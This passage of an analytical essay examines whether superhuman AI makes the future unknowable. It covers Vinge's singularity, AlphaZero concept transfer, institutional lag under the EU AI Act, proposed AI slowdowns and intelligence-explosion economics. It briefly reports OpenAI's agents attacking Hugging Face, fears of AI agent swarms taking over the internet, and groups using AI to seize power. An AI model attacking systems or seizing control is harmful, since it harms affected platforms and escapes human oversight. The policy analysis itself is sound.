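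Moravec had another answer, which accepts that ordinary people can't predict more capable minds but holds that some people could become more capable themselves. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge recalled meeting Moravec at a conference in 1982. Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because the change would look smooth to those taking part in it. He said, "I intend to ride that curve". Vinge allowed that his claim might be "a moot point" if people became smarter along the way. This only helps people who become smarter about as fast as the machines do, and everybody else would be unable to predict either group.

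### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

Researchers have also used chess to test whether people can learn how a superhuman player thinks. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025), Schut, Tomašev, McGrath and colleagues tried to extract some of its knowledge and teach it to people.

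The researchers searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from the lines it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They discarded most of these, keeping only concepts that were both teachable and new. A concept counted as teachable if a weaker version of the network played more like AlphaZero after training on positions that illustrated it. It counted as new if human games didn't already contain it.

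Four top grandmasters then tried to solve a set of chess positions on their own, saw what AlphaZero would have played in them, and finally tried new positions built on the same concepts. All four did better on the final set than on the first. Since AlphaZero's choice counted as the right answer, the grandmasters had in effect become better at predicting the moves of a much stronger player.

It's hard to imagine a goldfish doing this, so the experiment is good evidence that a large gap in ability isn't always the kind Vinge described, at least when both sides share the abstract rules. It is weaker evidence about how much of the gap people could close. Only four players took part, and some of their improvement may have come from practice. The researchers had also kept only the concepts that a weaker player could learn, so the results can't show how much of AlphaZero's strength lies in concepts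 people could never learn. The grandmasters also had a teacher, and the researchers could inspect AlphaZero's network on any position they liked. AlphaZero had no reason to mislead them. A deceptive or much larger AI system might be harder to learn from.

### Limits on any mind, and a proof by an AI

Nielsen thought that people could learn a lot about a superhuman mind from the limits that apply to every mind. The theory of relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, so faster-than-light signalling is very probably impossible, even for a superhuman mind. In 1982, two groups showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. Nielsen took this as a sign that existing theories imply many more limits that nobody has found yet.

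Some limits come from mathematics. One of Nielsen's examples is Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of computing the output of a huge circuit of logic gates from a very short description of it. If the description gives each gate a number 100 binary digits long, the circuit can have about 10^30 gates. A machine that worked through a billion billion of them a second would take about 40,000 years. Mathematicians have proved that no conventional algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in running time in every case. Vinge, who had once suggested that after the singularity people might attain any goal they could state and measure, accepted that Nielsen had found clear exceptions.

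Knowing a limit lets people rule out some futures, but not predict which of the others will happen. Nielsen himself wasn't sure that people could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop. But he complained that mathematicians had settled almost none of the central questions about which problems computers can solve efficiently, and argued that the answers would show what even a dominant AI could not do.

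An AI has since supplied one of those answers. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI system's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about puzzles in which one has to colour a set of points. Each rule links two points so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other, for example "if this one is red, that one must be blue". If one can obey all the rules, the puzzle is easy, because one can try each colour on a single point and follow the rules from there. The conjecture is that when a few rules have to be broken, it is NP-hard even to tell puzzles in which one can obey nearly all the rules from puzzles in which one can obey hardly any. "NP-hard" means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

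One consequence concerns the problem of splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The standard method always gets at least about 87.8 percent of the maximum number of such links. Researchers had already shown that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard if the conjecture is true, and the proof shows that it is. So if there are problems whose solutions are quick to check but not quick to find, as most experts believe but nobody has proved, then no fast method can guarantee more than this percentage, and even a superintelligence couldn't find one. An AI has therefore helped people to predict what later AIs won't be able to do.

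People had not foreseen how the proof would work. Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Experts had not even agreed on whether the conjecture was true, whereas the amateur in the chess game at least knows who will win.

They could still check the proof. OpenAI released a version for Lean, a program that tests every step mechanically. Users have to confirm that the statement at the top is the conjecture, but that takes much less time than following the argument. They can then be confident that the result is true before they understand why. A goldfish can't check anything, so the comparison fails here too.

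But people can check a discovery only after it is made, so checking doesn't help them predict it. Proofs are also the easiest kind of superhuman work to check, because they are already right or wrong on the day they appear. If a superhuman adviser recommended a new constitution or a way to run a central bank, people might need decades to find out whether the advice was good, and no program could verify it beforehand.

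### Vinge's retreat from "unknowable"

By the end of the 1998 debate, Vinge was defending much less than he had told Wired. In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) claimed only that superhuman intelligence seemed a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones. He added that this did not specify what the world would look like afterwards, and that he enjoyed speculating about it, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so.

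Hanson had asked Vinge to go further and rebuke the fans who told other people not to analyse the world after the singularity. Vinge did not quite do this, but he replied that if the transition was slow, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death", which makes sense only if some speculations are better than others.

The milder wording is easy to accept. It draws a comparison with past progress and fits the chess case, where a person can find a machine's moves less understandable than a human player's and still know that the machine will win. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, wrote that it was hard to object much to this wording. He also granted that future minds might think in ways radically different from ours.

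Vinge's beliefs changed less than the claims he was willing to argue for. In his replies to the commentators, he said that his intuition still favoured the strong version. Ten years later he told Orban that he was "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people, and brought up the goldfish again. Nearly twenty years after his essay, in Education Futures' *the singularity and schools an interview with vernor vinge*, he still described the change as "vast and unknowable". He seems never to have published an argument for this intuition.

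Once he and Vinge agreed on the wording, Hanson thought their real disagreement was about timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that if their descendants kept improving their technology for another billion years, superhuman minds might well appear and the world would be very hard to picture now. Vinge expected such a change within a few years of the first superhuman machines. In September 1998 he rated a "very hard takeoff" as the most likely outcome, and Hanson complained that Vinge had supported this speed with little more than an analogy to evolution.

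## The argument from speed: forecasts, laws and institutions

The speed that Hanson and Vinge disagreed about supports its own argument for unpredictability, which would apply even if machines were no cleverer than people and simply did research faster:

1. A forecast stays reliable over a certain amount of change, not a certain number of years.
2. Acceleration packs more change into each year, so forecasts reach fewer years ahead.
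3. Institutions need a roughly fixed calendar time to respond to a change.
4. Beyond some pace, therefore, institutions must decide about conditions that nobody can foresee when they start work.

The conclusion is much weaker than "unknowable", because somebody may still foresee those conditions shortly before they arrive.

### Where a three-year law breaks even

Suppose forecasts are reliable over as much change as now happens in five years, and a law takes three years from the first draft to the day it applies. Legislators can then foresee the conditions on that day with two years to spare. If change becomes s times as fast, forecasts are reliable for only 5/s years, but the law still takes three. Once s exceeds 5/3, or about 1.67, legislators starting a draft can no longer reliably forecast the conditions in which the law will first apply.

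| Pace of change | Forecast horizon | Change while the law is in preparation | Preparation time beyond the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 5 years | 3 years' worth | None |
| 1.67 times | 3 years | 5 years' worth | None |
| 3 times | 20 months | 9 years' worth | 16 months |
| 10 times | 6 months | 30 years' worth | 30 months |

The break-even pace is the horizon at today's pace divided by the institutional lag. Doubling the horizon or halving the lag would double the break-even pace.

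A rising pace of change is harder to plan for than a steady high one. Suppose the pace starts at today's level and doubles every year. The next three years then contain about ten years' worth of change at today's pace, and a forecast that would have lasted five years runs out after 26 months. Legislators who need three years to pass a law would seem to have two years to spare when they start, but the forecast would run out before they finished.

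The break-even point is not a sharp threshold, though, because a law has to work for years after it takes effect, and in this example the forecasts already run out two years into its life at today's pace. Legislatures manage because they can amend laws that turn out badly, and correcting a mistake soon enough is a decent substitute for foreseeing it. But speed makes correction harder as well as planning. If an amendment also takes three years, then at ten times today's pace a mistake goes uncorrected through 30 years' worth of change.

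### The twentieth century in ten years

The philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse made the fullest case for worrying about this in 2025, in their paper for Forethought on preparing for an intelligence explosion. They think AI will more likely than not bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. (Whether research could speed up that much is largely a question for economists.)

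To show what such a decade would be like, they compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb around 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

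The missile crisis is the most useful of these examples because Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course. This is one man's judgment in hindsight, but he took part in the deliberations, and 24 hours is close to what the compressed version allows.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are worried because AI would not speed everything up equally. It would speed up mathematics much more than research that has to wait for experiments, and it would not speed up people's brains at all. If everything sped up equally, people included, history would be the same but shorter. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version of the century, in which technology changes at its real historical pace but everybody is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. People would have less time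 to understand each new development and would be more likely to make a serious mistake.

They claim that decisions in a fast century would get worse relative to what depended on them, but not that the century would be worse than a slow one, since its medicines would also arrive sooner.

### Does foresight run out with change or with time?

The first premise is true of weather forecasts, whose errors grow as more happens in the atmosphere. It also fits some forecasts about technology. Forethought notes that the price of solar power per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. That is a fall of about 27 percent each time capacity doubled. Anyone who trusts this pattern can estimate the price after the next doubling, whether the doubling takes three years or three months. If capacity grows faster, the forecast is as good as before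 but covers less calendar time.

Other forecasts depend on the calendar. An American president's term lasts four years however fast computers improve, and winter comes at the same time each year. Nearly everybody who will be 40 in 2046 is already alive, so a planner can estimate their number now, though new medicines or a catastrophe could change how many survive. Acceleration barely reduces how far ahead these forecasts can reach, and much government planning, including for pensions and school places, relies on them.

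Uneven acceleration creates the opposite problem, because forecasters learned their trade in a world where software, medicine and law moved at familiar relative speeds. If software moves ten times as fast while drug trials hardly speed up, the result is a combination nobody has seen before, and a forecast might fail after much less than five years' worth of change. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that even somebody trying hard in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the next century's main problems and ideas. Acceleration would do little to shorten the forecasting horizon for developments like those, because it was already short.

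The premise therefore holds best for what AI can do and what people will do with it. Acceleration would be greatest in these two areas, and a law on AI has to anticipate both.

### How long a law takes

The European Union's AI Act, the first broad law on AI, provides real dates to replace the hypothetical three years. The first four rows come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the others from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

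| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | |
| Council agrees its position | 6 December 2022 | 1 year 7 months |
| Council and Parliament reach a deal | 9 December 2023 | 2 years 7 months |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| First bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Rules for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
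| Most rules apply and enforcement begins | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside products apply | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

If forecasts were reliable for five years' worth of change, then at today's pace the first rules would apply within the forecast period, but the last would apply more than two years after it ended.

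The Act also shows what happens when something unforeseen occurs while a law is being made. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council agreed its position. The Commission's original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, so the negotiators added some. Those rules began to apply two years and eight months after the release, and enforcement began a year after that. This response was quick compared with the others in the table, because a suitable bill was already going through the legislative process.

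AI changed a great deal in the meantime. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were like Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

But the same institutions can move several times faster when the text is short and most of them support it. The EU's first big amendment to the Act took eight months, from a proposal on 19 November 2025 to entry into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Its new ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent began to apply on 2 December 2026, less than seven months after negotiators agreed on it.

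Its most important effect, however, was to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, six days before they were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that businesses had worried about the original date because there were too few technical standards and guidelines to tell them how to comply. Making the law usable took longer than passing it. Even an eight-month lag would break even at only 7.5 times today's pace.

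Institutions move faster in emergencies, but the law sets a minimum time for some steps. Forethought gives the example of the first American covid vaccine. The Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting about authorising it almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency must publish notice of such meetings at least 15 days ahead. At ten times today's pace, as much would change in those 15 days as now changes in five months.

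International agreement is slower still. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned the General Assembly about AI in 2017, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on governing AI in July 2026. Guterres told the meeting that companies were deploying AI faster than anyone could keep up, including the people building it, according to the UN's *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. In September, when reporters asked why the following week's gathering of world leaders should not also be an AI summit, he said there wasn't time to prepare one properly, Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'* reported.

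On 23 November 2026, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and basic transparency requirements, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). If countries met the deadline, they would finish ten years after his first warning and would still have to put the framework into practice. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, before the deadline.

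### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge argued that regulators face a dilemma even when they watch a technology closely. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but don't yet know which harms to prevent. By the time they see the harms, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. One of his examples was an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

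The faster a technology spreads, the less time legislators have between learning of its harms and losing the chance to change it. Suppose the harms become clear after four years of use, and after ten years the technology is too entrenched to change. Legislators then have six years to act, which is enough for a law that takes three years to pass. If the technology spreads ten times as fast, the harms become clear after about five months and it is entrenched after twelve, so the same law arrives more than two years too late. The legislators are late even though they made no forecast and waited for evidence, as cautious people often recommend.

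Collingridge advised preferring technologies and policies that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong. That is sound advice however fast technology changes, but it is harder to follow when competitors are rushing to build on the new technology.

Legal scholars call the law's tendency to fall behind technology the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, an American law professor who helped popularize the term, gives two causes: legislators write rules for existing technology, and the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update those rules have become slower. For example, a 1986 American law let investigators obtain emails without a search warrant if a provider had stored them for more than 180 days. Storage was expensive then, so it seemed reasonable to treat old messages as abandoned. Storage later became so cheap that people left years of private emails on their providers'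 servers, but Congress did not change the rule.

MacAskill and Moorhouse write that a technology explosion would make the pacing problem ten times worse. The change is more abrupt in the example of the three-year law, where legislators who have enough foresight at today's pace would fall short by 25 years' worth of change at ten times the pace.

Some law, however, hardly has a pacing problem because it doesn't mention any technology. Somebody who carelessly injures a neighbour with a machine invented yesterday may owe damages under centuries-old principles. Such general rules don't depend on forecasts, though courts still need time to work out how they apply to new cases. But they are better at compensating people for ordinary accidents than at preventing a catastrophe, after which there may be nobody to sue or nobody able to pay.

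### Rules written in advance

Institutions can also decide in advance what will happen if a measurable quantity crosses a threshold. Stock exchanges do this with circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices move too far too fast.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. At one point the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points. Much of the trading was between computers, and no committee could have met in time to respond. At 2:45 in the afternoon, an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. Prices steadied and soon began to rise. American regulators took nearly five months to publish their account of the crash.

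The pause worked even though nobody had predicted the crash or understood its cause. In June 2010, regulators extended the idea to individual shares, with a five-minute trading halt for any large company whose share price moved by 10 percent within five minutes. They took weeks to write this rule, but a computer can apply it at once. Writing a rule in advance therefore gives people time to decide what to do, because only the response has to keep up with events.

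This is a good answer to the third premise, but it works only for some problems. It suits an exchange because prices are tracked continuously and a short halt does little harm and is easy to reverse. Even there, the threshold has to be right. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within the first week, after it twice ended trading early. Many observers thought it had made the falls in share prices worse, because investors hurried to sell before the halt.

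Nobody has an equally good measure of AI progress. Forethought suggests agreeing in advance on a trigger that would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Someone would still have to notice in time that this had happened. Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, supported a simpler advance rule at the November summit where Guterres spoke. She agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to an AI company's models in an emergency, and said the switch had to be a condition of the sale, allAfrica reported. This rule doesn't require a forecast of what the emergency will be, but it would protect Barbados only from models it had bought, not from an attack launched elsewhere.

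### Can AI help institutions keep up?

If AI makes the world change faster, it might also help governments act faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems that forecast better than the best human forecasters, advise on policy and help rivals negotiate. An AI negotiator could read both sides' secrets, propose a deal and then delete its record of the secrets.

The break-even formula shows how much this would help. Suppose one of the law's three years goes on research and drafting, and AI reduces that year to almost nothing. The lag falls to two years, and the break-even pace rises from 1.67 to 2.5. If AI forecasters also double the horizon, to ten years' worth of change, the pace rises to 5. That is a large improvement, but only half of what a century of change in a decade would require. The remaining two years are for hearings, bargaining, votes and compliance by firms. AI could shorten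 some of these steps, but others are slow because people have to be persuaded or because rules give the public time to object.

Private organisations can adapt much faster. In *Import AI 458*, a 2026 issue of his newsletter, Jack Clark writes that work at Anthropic changes radically every three or four months, so some employees switch roles several times a year. He adds that people often slow the AI systems down. But a company can reorganise without asking its competitors or the public, whereas a legislature exists partly to give them a say.

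Governments may not use the help that is available. In March 2025, according to Forethought, American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models. Politicians also tend to choose advisers for loyalty and shared ideology, and might ignore unwelcome advice from an AI. Both problems take years to fix, but people can start before an intelligence explosion.

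Some problems can sensibly wait until AI is good enough to solve them. There is little point in spending years searching for drugs by hand if AI will soon search far faster, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think that most work on the risks of nanotechnology can wait because the technology will probably come late in the explosion. They give three main reasons why other problems cannot wait.

Some dangers may arrive before AI is capable enough to help with them. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country or an AI company. More capable AI couldn't restore the balance of power later, because the same group would control it. New weapons and AI-driven propaganda might also come early.

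Other tasks, such as negotiating a treaty, training officials or replacing a political leader, can each take years however good the advice is. Norms that countries set now may also last a long time. The last major agreement on outer space, for example, has stood for nearly 60 years.

Finally, some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the power and resources that superintelligence brings over a 20 percent chance of getting all of them. They could agree now to share, but once one of them had won, the winner would have no reason to agree.

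If forecasts reach only as far ahead as the argument from speed implies, early rules may target the wrong problems. The bargain between rivals avoids this weakness because it depends on neither side being able to foresee the winner, so unpredictability makes agreement easier. It would be harder to convince each side that the other would keep its promise.

### Setting a speed limit

A more direct reply is to slow AI development. On 12 September 2026, in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei called for AI companies to slow down to give safety research and oversight more time to catch up, according to Zee News' *It can take over the internet*. TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* describes the three steps he proposed. Companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and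 governments would try to bring in authoritarian states. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed with him within hours.

One of Amodei's ideas is a speed limit on models that can improve themselves. DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility* summarises his argument that a country that slows from extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up little strategic advantage but may gain a lot of safety. He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. The worked example supports his view that partial limits are useful. Slowing from ten times today's pace to five would double the forecast horizon from six months to a year, and slowing to three would extend it to 20 months. The three-year law would still be late in both cases, but an eight-month amendment would be in time.

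Institutions would also have to agree on a speed limit, which takes time. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. That is about as long as the EU needed for one amendment, among governments already used to making law together. President Trump dismissed the concerns, Mark Zuckerberg distanced Meta from the proposal, and nobody knows whether China would take part. Clark had written in May that an orderly slowdown would likely be good, but that without worldwide coordination, commercial and national rivalry would keep the pace up.

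MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people could slow an intelligence explosion by making the easier improvements to AI software sooner. This would leave fewer improvements for the explosion itself, so its peak would be lower and everyone would have longer to adjust. In the short run, this is nearly the opposite of what Amodei wants. It also depends on knowing roughly how much AI software can still improve, and making improvements early might start the explosion it was meant to slow.

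### Hanson's answer to "social shear"

All these replies accept that society will face the full pace of invention. In the 1998 posts by Hal Finney and colleagues, Finney suggested that it might not. He imagined laboratories producing new ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Some people would push ahead as fast as they could, some would hang back, and others would try to hold society together. He called the strain between them "social shear", after the force that makes a material's layers slide past one another.

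Hanson replied that there had always been many more ideas than people could put to use, and that the rate at which they could absorb changes had long been a limit on economic growth. If he is right, the second premise is exaggerated. A thousand inventions in a year wouldn't bring a thousand inventions' worth of change to hospitals, schools and farms, because people would still have to buy the new things, learn to use them and rebuild their work around them. A legislature that regulates hospitals would then only have to keep up with the changes hospitals adopt, which would come more slowly than the inventions.

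His reply is persuasive about technologies that need millions of willing users. But it is about the average pace, and Finney was worried about the gap between the fastest and the slowest. When a company reorganises itself every few months and a ministry can't get permission to use last year's model, we can learn little about either from the average.

Some technologies can also affect people when hardly anyone has adopted them. A new weapon matters as soon as one army or terrorist group has it. The flash crash affected investors who had never used a trading program. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, the platform's staff had to deal with a capability that neither they nor their customers had chosen to adopt.

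## Economic objections: would the acceleration happen, and how far would it go?

Hanson's reply to Finney was about how fast people can put inventions to use. It leaves open whether automated research would make inventions arrive much faster, and what might limit that speedup. Economists usually study these questions with an equation that Charles Jones, now at Stanford University, proposed in 1995 to describe how research produces technology.

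### The research production function

Jones's equation gives the speed at which a technology's level, A, rises when people put a research effort of E into it:

dA/dt = δ × E^λ × A^(1−β)

Ord starts from the same equation, in which δ sets the general pace, λ measures the returns to adding researchers and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only 41 percent, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total.

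Each time the technology level A doubles, research effort must therefore rise by a factor of 2^(1/r) to keep the percentage growth rate constant, where r is the returns ratio, λ/β. That means 41 percent more effort if r is 2, and four times as much effort if r is 0.5.

In most industries, the extra effort comes from hiring people. Once AI does all the research on AI software, each doubling of A also doubles E. That is more than enough if r is above 1 and too little if r is below 1.

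The table shows how much depends on the exact value. It assumes full automation, a fixed stock of chips and λ = 1. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for the efficiency of training software that appears in Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

| Returns ratio r | Extra effort needed per doubling | Length of the next doubling | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
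|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 138% | 19% longer | never |
| 1 | 100% | the same | never |
| 1.1 | 88% | 6% shorter | 5.5 years |
| 1.39 | 65% | 18% shorter | 23 months |
| 1.9 | 44% | 28% shorter | 14 months |

With a ratio below 1, progress keeps slowing but doesn't stop. At r = 0.8, software would still become a hundred times as efficient in a little over four years. The table leaves out any jump in speed when the AI workforce first arrives, and the jump could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that a researcher's working day corresponds to about 500,000 of them. If expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, that makes 20 million artificial researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands of human researchers that leading companies employ.

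### Estimates of the returns ratio

The ratio r is easier to estimate than λ or β alone. Suppose software improved at a steady percentage rate for several years while research effort kept growing. The extra effort must have exactly made up for ideas getting harder to find, so r is the number of times software efficiency doubled divided by the number of times effort doubled.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this comparison in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They measured effort by the number of human researchers in a field, and found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, modelled how such an explosion would unfold. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (November 2025), Ho and Whitfill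 counted published papers to measure effort in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ege Erdil and colleagues had earlier studied chess programs.

The newest estimate, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), uses the efficiency of running AI systems instead of training them. This measure fits the theory better, since running costs determine how many artificial researchers a company can afford. The table follows Tadepalli's comparison, whose ranges are not all calculated in the same way.

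| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI systems | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

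Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. The only central value below 1 is for chess, which has by far the best data on progress because programs have had ratings for decades. For the other fields, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement and had to assume it was constant.

Chan and 21 co-authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for the three fields. This gave λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and r of about 1.39. With these values, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast in about 17 months.

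The 17-month estimate is less reliable than the ratio r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if adding researchers made each one more productive. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic, and hope that the errors in λ and β largely cancel out in the ratio. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.39, reaching the tenfold pace takes 23 months, as in the first table. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on λ and β separately, and the data barely constrain their values.

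The choice of what to count as effort matters even more. Ho and Whitfill also describe a measure based on OpenAI's own inputs since the release of ChatGPT. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model software became about three times as efficient each year. The measure gives computing two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. By this measure, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, so r is about 0.96. Counting papers gave 1.89 for the same kind of software.

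Neither measure is clearly right, because papers leave out most of what companies do, and company inputs leave out the academic research that companies use. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than company effort, so including it would raise r. But Chan and colleagues point out that some software improvements, including the transformer design behind today's language models, help mainly when computing power is plentiful. Some of the gains attributed to software in historical data may therefore have depended on more chips, in which case r would be lower if the number of chips stayed fixed.

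### Harder ideas and one-time gains

The oldest objection is that easy discoveries come first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues documented this in 2020 in areas including crops, medicines and computer chips. Keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as it had in the early 1970s.

This is a fair objection to Good's "unquestionably", but Jones's equation already includes it as β. Chips show that ideas can get much harder to find while r stays high. An 18-fold rise in effort is a little over four doublings, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times over the same period, so r was near 5. Bloom's measure of effort includes equipment as well as people, and the ratio for people alone would be lower. Progress in chips did not become explosive, because people did most of the designing and better chips did not produce more people.

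Hanson made a related objection in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He argued that if people or machines start to think faster, some kinds of production become cheaper and world output jumps, but this happens only once and gives no reason to expect faster growth afterwards. Computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because their design tasks got harder too. He compared this with school, where students learn how to learn, but teachers cover the most valuable ideas first and extra years eventually add less.

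Hanson is right about any gain that comes from outside the feedback loop. If a company doubles its research staff and then stops hiring, Jones's equation gives a burst of progress that fades as ideas get harder to find. The reply is that under full automation the staff keeps growing, because each improvement adds to it. Hanson's engineers did get better tools from better chips, but the tools did only a small part of their job. He also conceded that a larger economy might grow faster, but he thought this process had been going on for millennia and so gave no reason to expect growth beyond what the historical acceleration suggested.

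Machines could come to do a larger share of the work than they have before. Chan and colleagues expect AI to replace people in more and more research tasks, so that each software advance speeds up more of the process that produces the next one. Hanson's objection therefore holds as long as people still do an important part of the work and their part doesn't shrink quickly.

### Computing power for experiments

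AI researchers, human or artificial, have to test their ideas on the same scarce chips. If software doubles the number of artificial researchers but the number of chips for experiments stays the same, research effort may increase by much less than a factor of two.

Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case, in which extra researchers always help but never fully make up for a lack of chips. Chips again have two thirds of the weight, so doubling the researchers alone multiplies effort by 2^(1/3), a 26 percent increase. Every estimate of r then falls to a third of its value. The language-model estimate drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and the others also fall below 1.

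Whether the penalty is that large depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that an explosion requires researchers to be able to substitute labour for computing power fairly easily, and AI to improve faster than new ideas become harder to find. In their data, labour and computing are substitutes if only the total amount of computing matters, so the first requirement is met. But if experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, the requirement is not met, because labour and computing are strong complements, meaning that more of one is little use without more of the other.

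Suppose a laboratory tests a new training method on a model a thousandth the size of its best one. If the result carries over to the best model, millions of artificial researchers can learn a great deal from small tests. If it doesn't, each test has to grow along with the best model. Chan and colleagues point out that more efficient software doesn't remove this constraint, because it makes experiments and the largest training runs more efficient in the same proportion.

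Some evidence supports the hopeful case. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, using regularities called scaling laws, and more research might improve these predictions. Eth and Davidson's report for Forethought adds that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs cheaper. But researchers need to use small tests to identify which new ideas will work at full scale, which is harder than predicting how well a familiar method will perform. Ho and Whitfill suggest settling the question by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. The most informative tests would require a training run at the frontier, which only a few companies can afford.

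### Loops that include chips and money

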